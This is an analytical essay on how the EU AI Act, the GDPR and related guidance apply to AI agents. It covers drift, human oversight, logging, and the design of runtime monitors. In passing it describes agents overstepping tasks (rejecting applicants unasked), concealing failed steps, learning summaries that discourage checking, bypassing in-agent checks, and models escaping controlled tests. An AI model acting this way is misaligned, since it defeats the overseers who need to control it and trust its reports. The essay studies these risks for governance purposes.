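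An agent could also start screening applicants without anyone asking it to. For example, a manager might tell it to clear the inbox, and it might reject 50 applicants because that is the quickest way to finish. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The manager did not choose a high-risk use, and the software company excluded it, but 50 people still lost their chance of a job. If the manager had told the agent to fill the vacancy by Friday, the retailer would be easier to hold responsible, because filling a vacancy is recruitment whatever steps the agent takes.

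The retailer can avoid some of this by giving the agent no access to the applications inbox and no way to send rejections.

### When an agent changes in use

A provider assesses a high-risk system before releasing it, but an agent may behave differently six months later. An update, such as a new model or an extra tool, can change its behaviour. The agent can also change without an update, because it stores notes about past work or adjusts to feedback. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift.

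The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Companies need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr uses as a model.

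Schnurr applies the test to a retailer whose CV-screening tool has passed its assessment for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes together are likely to be a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

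- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, including senior ones.
- It retrains the tool every so often on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

Any of these could change who gets an interview. Whether the provider must repeat its assessment depends partly on what the first one covered, so the provider has a reason to describe the system broadly. A broad description takes more work at first but may save the provider from a second assessment.

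Schnurr also lists changes to human oversight among the changes that could affect compliance. If the instructions require a recruiter to read every rejected application, and the retailer stops doing this to save time, it may have substantially modified the system without changing the software. Even if it has not, it is no longer following the instructions.

Drift without an update is harder, because there may be no day on which anyone changed the system. The Act's exception for learning that the provider planned in advance may help. Suppose the office agent remembers which applicants the managers chose to interview. Its provider could document that these memories may affect the order of the shortlist but must never exclude anyone, and could run the same 200 test applications every month to check. If the agent began excluding applicants who live far from the shop, the provider would know the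 agent had exceeded the planned limits.

Without such tests and records, the provider could not tell planned adaptation from a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, marketing such an agent for recruitment will be unlawful once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

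Their conclusion is persuasive for agents whose drift cannot be traced. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and Article 14 requires that people can monitor them and detect anomalies. It is hard to see how a provider could show that it met either requirement if it did not know how its agent was changing. But the conclusion does not cover every agent that drifts, because a provider could log what the agent stores, limit what it may learn, or reset it regularly to the version it assessed. Customers would get a less adaptive agent, though many might prefer that for decisions about job applicants.

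A series of small updates can have the same effect as a large one. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments, to check whether changes that were each too small to count have together become substantial. He would otherwise keep routine updates out of the regime, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems, and he acknowledges that reassessments would add to their costs. (The think tank that published his paper, CERRE, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft.)

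A change to one system can also affect others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of an operation, and two others use that estimate when advising on anaesthesia and watching for complications on the ward. The first vendor updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients, as planned in its assessment. The other two now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them with, and the ward system may miss patients who are getting worse. The combination has become more dangerous, even if none of the three systems has undergone a substantial modification. Agents that act on each other's output could cause the same problem, and it is not obvious who would have to notice it.

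### What the code of practice asks of models

Autonomy matters more in the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission says in its answer on agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the model is designated as having systemic risk. Providers of such models must manage those risks, and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the code requires providers that sign it to assess four risks in every case: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. As well as asking the model questions and grading its answers, providers must evaluate it with tools and supporting software, for example by having it pursue a goal over a long series of actions as an agent would.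 They must also consider whether it learns adaptively, and whether it might collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them.

If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again. In deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the provider includes a safety margin, because tests can miss things and capabilities may improve. Independent evaluators also take part in the assessment.

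None of this gives the retailer's recruiters a way to oversee their agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model's developer can test how the model behaves as an agent in general, but cannot fully anticipate what will happen with a particular customer's tools, data and instructions. The code is also aimed at large-scale harm, so an agent that unfairly rejects 50 applicants for shop jobs would not normally pose a systemic risk, even though it may have seriously harmed each of them.

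### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act fits AI agents poorly. In their view, lawmakers designed it for systems that have clear boundaries when they go into use, carry fairly stable risks and involve companies with distinct roles. An agent that acquires new tools, adapts to its work and passes tasks to other agents may meet none of these conditions.

In one experiment they cite, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. With improved models and oversight tools, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An assessment based only on the results at Anthropic would not have reliably predicted the results at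 the newspaper.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's performance measures hard to apply to agents. A credit-scoring model's predictions can be compared with who later repaid. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct decision to measure its accuracy against. They conclude that policymakers need to change course soon.

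The Commission is more confident. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The statement came after several AI models had got out of controlled tests and into real companies' systems. The Commission added that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

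The Commission's answer may be a good one for models, though even that is disputed. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer is still testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the powers but needs more political backing, resources and expertise to use them. Even with the Commission's answer, the retailer still does not know who must make an agent open to human oversight when the agent's purpose was never clear.

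Nannini and colleagues' conclusion can be true even if the Commission is right that the rules suffice, because a law can cover agents adequately and still exclude some of them from the market. That exclusion is a problem for the companies that build those agents. Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism is more fundamental, because companies and authorities may be unable to tell in advance whether an agent complies.

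The Commission is probably right that the Act needs no separate definition of agents, because its existing definitions cover them and a new one could soon be out of date. Better guidance could settle much of the uncertainty about who becomes a provider. But guidance cannot extend Article 14 to a coding agent or a shopkeeping agent whose use is not high-risk, however little supervision it has. This seems reasonable for the shopkeeping agent, since the shop's owner bears most of the losses and has good reason to supervise it. The case for a legal duty is stronger when an agent can seriously harm people who did not choose to use it.

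The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas already listed. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to require human oversight of agents simply because they are highly autonomous.

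## When a human overseer counts as effective

A retailer might accept that its recruitment agent is high-risk and appoint a trained recruiter to oversee it, but she might confirm every shortlist within seconds. It is unclear whether such oversight would satisfy the AI Act, because no court has applied Article 14 yet. Courts and regulators have more experience with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018 it has restricted decisions made without human involvement, so they have had to work out when that involvement is real.

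### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The article covers banks that let software refuse loans and employers that let software reject applicants. They may do so only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

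The word "solely" seems to offer a way around the article. A bank could have an employee sign every refusal its software recommends, then argue that a person decided. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that the vast majority of AI deployments probably fall outside the article. People affected by those deployments lose its protection and may learn very little about what the human did.

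In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, on its own argument, would not have had to.

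A company that produces scores can therefore no longer rely on a later human signature if the person signing mostly follows the score. But the Court did not say how closely the person must follow the score for this to apply. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores probably draws strongly on the scores, while a bank that refuses 70 is a harder case. The refusal rate is also an imperfect sign of whether loan officers use their own judgment, because a conscientious officer would usually agree with a very accurate score.

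### What regulators look for

The EU's data protection authorities addressed rubber-stamping in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, token involvement does not count as human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time, but a reviewer with ten seconds for a loan file cannot consider all the data in it.

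The GDPR's standard for real human involvement resembles the AI Act's requirement that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but the two laws create different incentives. Under the GDPR, real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so a company benefits from claiming it. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system generally stays high-risk regardless of who reviews its output, and human oversight is one of the company's resulting obligations.

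Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but a minister can specify by regulation cases that do or do not count. The UK's data protection regulator also insists that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that academic papers, suppliers and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

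The recruiter who confirms shortlists within seconds would probably fail the British test. The employer could generally still use the shortlists, because the same Act permits automated decisions with safeguards. The employer must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

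The EU may also relax its rule on fully automated decisions through a second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and is separate from the AI amendments already in force. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticises the Commission's proposal for moving away from the general ban on such decisions. The proposal would also clarify that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. The test of human involvement would still matter, because Article 22 would still apply only to fully automated decisions.

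Member states objected early to the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a first compromise text in the Council that appeared to have removed them, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). That draft is a weak guide to the outcome, since the Council presidency produced five compromise texts between January and June, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Member states agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations could begin only once Parliament had settled its own position. Article 22 stays as it is until the two institutions agree on a text.

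### Approving each decision or supervising from outside

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that a person who only watches a system can provide more oversight than one who must approve every decision. It compares a human in the loop to a gate that every decision must pass through, and a human on the loop to a switch that can redirect or stop a running system.

Baum and Laux discuss a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it. For a payment agent, that could be the difference between a transfer that waits for a clerk's click and one that goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk objects. On the scale, this is one more increment of automation, but Baum and Laux think it gives the clerk a different kind of role.

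Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system consciously, and to intervene where necessary to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk whose approval is a required step in every transfer by an AI agent does not meet this definition if she clicks without judging anything. A colleague who reviews unusual transfers, knows how the agent tends to fail and can suspend it might qualify, even though most payments go out without her review.

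The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human was present in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A perfunctory human approval step can therefore satisfy the wording of Article 22 without providing any oversight.

The gap between Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the EU AI Act is narrower in practice, because regulators already read Article 22 as requiring a reviewer who can change the outcome. Article 14 also does more than require that someone can stop the system. It requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, which is sensible because a wrongful arrest is hard to undo. Requiring approval first also helps regardless of the reviewer's skill, because the action waits if the reviewer is absent. For irreversible actions, a mediocre approval step may be safer than a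 good stop control that someone has to reach in time.

Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to do both jobs, although they warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias. In that case, someone else could review the overall pattern of decisions, or the system could show the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A less obvious problem arises when an overseer has learned to judge cases the way the system does. In their example, an intensive care doctor has worked with a warning system for so long that it has changed her sense of which patients are in danger. She can still overrule it, but she may overlook the same things it does.

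### What happens to people who supervise AI

In February 2026 Anthropic published usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in while the agent works. The figures do not show whether experienced users caught more dangerous actions, since the data are observational and people may interrupt an agent because it is slow or has misunderstood them.

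Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. Their position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new experiment. They mainly argue that oversight wears down the overseer. An agent's user has to pursue her own task while granting permissions, checking results and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. After enough prompts, she stops paying attention to what she is approving, which they call approval fatigue.

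One study found that experienced developers coped with overseeing AI agents by taking shortcuts. They assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when the developer's judgement matters most. Agents can also misreport their own work, for example by concealing that a step failed, so an overseer who reads only the agent's summary may see no sign of a problem.

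Mitchell and colleagues also expect overseers to lose the underlying skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a more reliable machine gives its operator less practice and leaves her less prepared when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in 2025 at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will be as good as before when the software fails.

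Some of the other evidence is less directly relevant to oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from checking an agent's payments. Much of the research they rely on concerns people who use AI, and supervising it may affect people differently, particularly if they rotate between tasks. They make a good case that current working conditions damage oversight, but they do not establish that oversight must degrade anyone who does it.

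They reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is already working on the next ones. They also think agents are changing too fast for people's habits to catch up. That seems right for a clerk whose software changes every few months, but less obviously so for a programmer who has spent a year learning when to interrupt an agent.

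Poor oversight may change how an AI behaves. If a developer trains an agent to win approval, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the agent can learn to write smooth summaries that discourage checking, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk.

The AI Act expects overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system too much. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This percentage does not show whether they made more or fewer errors overall than they did without AI. If the AI cut the total from 40 errors to 22, for example, patients would be better off even if ten of the 22 came from automation bias.

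The same caution applies to the best-known review of the field, in which Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on making decisions and improved it on creating content. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than the human, and improved it where the human was better.

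The finding does not fully support the inference by Wilson and colleagues that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the human 70%, and the pair 85%, the pair counts as a loss because the AI alone did better, even though the pair did better than the human. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did on average outperform people working alone. The problem for the law of oversight is that a person who overrules a better system may mostly be changing decisions that were right. But accuracy is only one purpose of oversight, and a system with excellent average accuracy can still treat one group of applicants unfairly.

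Governments had adopted human oversight without much of this evidence. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies expected of them. He also concluded that the policies gave agencies a way to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Green wanted agencies to show that the proposed oversight would work before they used an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. Article 14 meets part of this proposal by requiring oversight to be effective and making the provider plan for it. But most high-risk systems can go on sale without a regulator seeing results from real overseers.

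### Who takes the blame

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

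In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. US crash investigators found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator was looking at her phone. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

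The operator could probably have braked in time if she had been watching. But the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly, sitting still for hours in case a machine fails. The legal scholar Melanie Fink has raised the concern that, under Article 14, a person may bear responsibility for a system they have little practical ability to control.

Wilson and colleagues add that companies profit from saying there is a human in the loop. They use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for when a company or commentator mentions a human in the loop to make a system look safe without explaining what that person does. They suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it. They also point to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which gave companies a reason to add a human by excluding systems in which one played a role. The Commission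 withdrew that proposal in February 2025.

The AI Act is less open to this charge than its critics suggest. It places oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, who also face the fines for breaching them. If a bank gives an employee no time to read the files, the bank has failed to support her. Product law also helps. Member states must apply the EU's revised rules on product liability by 9 December 2026, and Bauer notes that these include duties to disclose evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the product was defective. An injured person may then have a claim against the manufacturer without proving exactly how the software failed.

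None of this stops an employer from disciplining the overseer, or a prosecutor from charging her. Logs could even make either easier, because they may show her name next to an approval but omit the 300 others she had to give that afternoon. An organisation that wanted to be fair would record her workload and what was on her screen along with her decision.

### Training, time and planted errors

If oversight fails because of how companies arrange the work, they can arrange it differently. Mitchell and colleagues collect measures for the developers who design the agent and the organisations that use it. Several aim to make the overseer think before she sees the AI's answer. For example, the retailer's recruiter could rate ten applications herself before opening the agent's ranking. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first answer one sees, and records where she and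 the agent disagreed.

An agent can also ask for approval only when a decision needs judgement. It could finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, after software has run any automatic checks, instead of requesting permission for 60 small steps. Fewer requests would give the overseer more time to review each one. But one click would then approve many actions, so consequential ones still need separate approval.

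Training should cover the system's typical errors, the difference between fluent and correct output, and how overseers can tell when their attention is slipping. Overseers also need to do the underlying task without AI from time to time. A hospital following this advice would schedule some examinations without the software and have to accept that they might be slower or less accurate. Breaks and rotation help with fatigue.

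The retailer should also consider the overseer's incentives. A hiring manager whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly has a reason not to question the shortlist, so someone else should oversee the agent. Productivity targets can have the same effect on an independent reviewer.

The most direct way to test whether a human overseer is effective is to plant errors, as in AESIA's "forced error" mode, and count how many the overseer catches. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 in the morning and 11 of 20 in the late afternoon, her shift may be too long. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or more training.

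AESIA keeps its forced errors out of live use. This precaution matters less in recruitment. A retailer, for example, could safely plant a wrong rejection in a live queue as long as the software withdrew it before any rejection letter went out.

Companies can also watch for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Fewer objections could mean that the reviewer has given up or that the agent has improved, and planting errors can help companies tell which. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of measurement is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data to judge staff. Targets can also distort the results. If the retailer told recruiters to overrule 5% of shortlists, they would soon do so whether or not the shortlists were wrong.

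Early evidence suggests that users may dislike designs that add friction to reduce overreliance, so a provider competing for customers has a reason to leave them out. This is an argument for putting such measures in a standard, which would apply to competitors too.

### Oversight set in advance

Even a rested and well-trained person cannot follow an agent that takes hundreds of small steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the human's work to before and after the agent acts. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence by sorting messages, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining minor requests, dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would save her little work compared with answering the mail herself. But if she only reviewed overall patterns every few weeks, she could miss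 a breach of confidence until after it had done damage.

The overseer therefore sets what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda: rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. For instance, the agenda might forbid the agent to mention unpublished results to anyone outside the group and require it to pass her every message from a journalist. After the agent has acted, she inspects its logs and justifications and revises the agenda for the next round.

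Managers have long supervised people this way, by setting goals beforehand and judging results later. But a human secretary also learns what matters to the boss through training and conversation, and can explain whether she has understood. An AI agent offers no such assurance, so the research leader has to spell out the plans and values behind her instructions. Otherwise the agent may act like a self-driving car that brakes and merges faultlessly but drives fast, when its owner wanted above all to arrive safely.

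Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the agenda is morally answerable for what the agent does, even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This does not settle who pays damages, but it does shift attention away from whoever was at the screen. They distinguish failures in specifying the agenda, translating it for the agent, complying with it and inspecting the results, with responsibility lying in a different place for each. For example, the specification failed if the research leader forgot to mention confidential data, and the inspection failed if the log showed a leak and she never opened it.

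Some of the earlier difficulties return with inspection, because reading logs is tedious and people get worse at it over time. An agenda also cannot cover what nobody anticipated. Baum and colleagues list the illusion of control among the objections they address, and a long set of rules could easily create that illusion.

They argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14 because it adds to live oversight and does not replace it. Advance limits alone would probably not be enough, because someone who only wrote the rules beforehand is not watching the agent and cannot stop it. The conditions for handing a matter back connect those limits to live oversight by bringing in a person while she can still change the result.

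For the retailer, the limits might allow the agent to rank applicants but never to send a rejection. The agent would also have to pause if it was about to rank more than 20 people at the bottom for the same reason, such as a gap in their employment. The recruiter could then spend her afternoon reviewing the cases that triggered the pause instead of confirming 400 rankings. The retailer would still need to check the threshold against the logs, because the agent would never pause if the threshold were too high.

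## Monitoring duties and how automated monitors work

To make its agent pause before ranking too many applicants low, the retailer needs software that watches the agent and records what it does. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce such records and companies to monitor the systems. It does not require an automated monitor, but a company whose agent takes thousands of actions a day could hardly monitor it without one.

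### Logs the system must record

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring. A recruiter's nightly notes on what the agent had done would not satisfy the article, because the system itself must do the recording.

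For most systems, the provider chooses which events to record. The exception is remote biometric identification systems, which must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For a recruitment agent, a log of outgoing emails would miss every applicant the agent never contacted, so the provider would probably also want to record each ranking and the version of the model that produced it. Standards should eventually give more detail. CEN put out a draft on logging for comment in May, and Nannini and colleagues list a separate supporting draft on AI system logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970.

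Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs to the extent that the logs are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. If the retailer's agent runs on the software company's servers, the software company may hold most of them. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

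Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough. An applicant whom the agent rejected in January might not learn until September that it had given lower rankings to everyone with a career gap. If the retailer had deleted the logs in July, it could no longer show why the agent rejected her. She could argue that six months was too short for a recruitment system, and the retailer could reply that data protection law forbids keeping applicants' details longer than necessary.

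An agent's actions can also leave records with several companies. The calendar service may have a record of the interviews, the model's developer may have the prompts, and the retailer may have the emails. None of the logging articles requires anyone to combine these records.

### What providers and deployers must do

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires automatic recording of events but not automatic monitoring. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider, but it does not specify how often they must check. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance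 rules in financial law.

Article 72 requires providers to set up a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the high-risk requirements. They must base this work on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can check their monitoring against the plan.

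Article 72 also requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. This partly covers Schnurr's hospital example, in which an update to one system made two others less reliable. The provider of the ward system would have to consider what happens when the scores its system receives change, but Article 72 does not itself oblige the vendor of the system producing those scores to announce an update.

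Providers depend on deployers for much of the data, but deployers have to inform them only "where relevant". A provider whose software runs entirely on deployers' computers may see only what deployers choose to send. The duty also excludes law enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data, so the provider of a police system may know less about its failures than the provider of a hiring tool.

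The Act assigns human oversight to natural persons, but it assigns monitoring to deployers and providers, which are usually organisations. The retailer can therefore use software to search the logs for unusual patterns. Someone still has to decide which patterns matter and whether a finding justifies suspending the agent. This does not settle whether software could also perform part of the human-oversight duty.

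### Why a complete log may not be enough

Suppose the retailer's agent sends 50 rejection emails overnight by mistake, and an authority asks whether anyone could have stopped it. The log lists each email, when it was sent and whether the agent had permission to send it. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that the authority cannot answer its question from such a log, even if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it.

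A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question of fact if some procedure can recover the right answer from the record alone. An agent's logs could be identical on two nights even if an employee could have stopped it only on the first. On that night, she had the right to stop the agent and ten minutes to do so before the first email left. On the second night, her access rights had expired the day before. Any procedure that uses only the log must give the same answer for both nights, so the log is not enough to establish whether she could have stopped the agent.

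Janssen concludes that a record must also label events with the categories that matter in law, such as "personal data" or "external recipient", and describe how the events relate to each other. For example, to show whether a human could have intervened, the record would need to include who had the authority to override the agent at that moment and how much time they had.

Labels and links matter even more when several agents work together. In Janssen's example, one agent may read confidential documents about a planned deal, and another may send messages to a trading desk. Each action is allowed on its own. The organisation breaks the rules only if information from the documents reaches the traders, and a list of the two actions does not show whether it did.

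The argument is sound but narrow, because investigators can look beyond the agent's log. They could check the staff rota and access records and ask the employee, though this takes time and some of the evidence may be gone by then. The argument is therefore most useful as design advice. A provider that wants to prove oversight was possible should have the system record, when the agent acts, who has the right to override it and how much time they have to do so.

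Even that record would not show that the employee was awake. Janssen accepts that a record with labels and links can still be false or incomplete, and does not claim that Article 12 requires such a record. The argument also leaves out fairness, which is a property of many decisions together. Janssen plans to test the argument by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different records. One panel would get a plain log, another a log with links between events, and the third a log with links and legal labels. The report has no results yet. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the one with the fullest record, the argument would be wrong or trivial for such cases.

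### How an automated monitor handles an action

Suppose that the agent has read 400 applications and now proposes to email a spreadsheet of the applicants to an outside address. A monitor that checks actions in advance would take four steps:

1. It intercepts the email before it leaves. The monitor has to sit between the agent and the mail system, so that the agent cannot send anything except through it.
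2. It checks the email against fixed rules, asks an AI model to assess it, or does both. A rule might catch any attachment with personal data that is going outside the company. A model could also consider whether this recipient plausibly needs the data.
3. It lets the email go, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.
4. It logs the proposed action, the result of the checks and the decision.

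Rules cost little to run and are predictable, but they catch only what someone anticipated. A model can handle a message that no rule describes, but it costs more to run and may judge two similar messages differently.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a monitor must also take the agent's earlier steps into account. Reading a database and sending an email are each usually harmless, but an email sent after the agent has read confidential data may be a leak. Other controls deal with this badly. An instruction never to send customer data makes a leak less likely but cannot rule one out. Access rights can block email entirely, but they usually cannot block it only after the agent has read confidential data. A filter that looks for sensitive content may miss a message that reveals a confidential deal in ordinary words.

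Another weakness of checks inside the agent's own code is that an agent that can write code may be able to bypass them. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want the monitor to run outside the agent.

A monitor can also read logs of actions that the agent has already completed. It can then raise an alarm but cannot prevent those actions. A company that rents an agent from someone else and receives only its logs may be limited to this kind of monitoring.

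The company must also decide what happens when the monitor breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking the agent the only acceptable response, at least where the law requires guarantees. Blocking suits the retailer, whose applicants can wait until the morning, but it is less suitable for an emergency call centre because callers cannot wait.

### A formal version

Kaptein and colleagues describe the monitor mathematically. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that is building such a monitor. They use these symbols:

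- A is the agent, together with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- Pᵢ is the agent's path so far, meaning the i steps it has completed. Each step has a type, an input and an output.
- s∗ is the action the agent proposes to take next. It has a type and an input but no output yet.
- Σ is information shared across all of the company's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data.
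- πⱼ is policy number j. It takes the other four and returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would violate that policy.

The policy is written as πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]. Ordinary access control is a simple case in which the policy considers only the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 if the action is allowed or 1 if it is forbidden.

The monitor combines n policies into one score, vᵢ, which is meant to be the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

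vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

For the email with the spreadsheet, one policy might score outgoing messages by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If applications count as 3 on a scale that ends at 5, this policy returns 0.6. A second policy's score might rise with the length of the task, reaching 0.2 after 40 of at most 200 steps. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.68.

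A decision function, δ, turns the score into one of three outcomes: the monitor lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers", which means pausing to ask a person, alert someone or give the agent a hint. If the company steers above 0.5 and blocks above 0.9, the email waits for a person. The person's approval then becomes part of the path, and later checks can take it into account.

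The company aims to get as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations below a budget, B. If it aimed only to limit violations, the best monitor would block everything.

The formula gives the true probability only if the policies' risks are independent. Two policies that each score the same danger at 0.5 produce a combined score of 0.75, although there is still only one danger. The combined score also rises as policies are added, even when each score is low. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce about 0.40, so a company that keeps adding sensible rules may eventually block useful work. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy without enforcement at first, to see what it would have stopped.

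The scores are also not yet real probabilities. Converting them would require a large number of agents' paths labeled as violations or not, and labeled data do not exist at that scale. Kyvvu's own monitor treats its scores as measures of severity.

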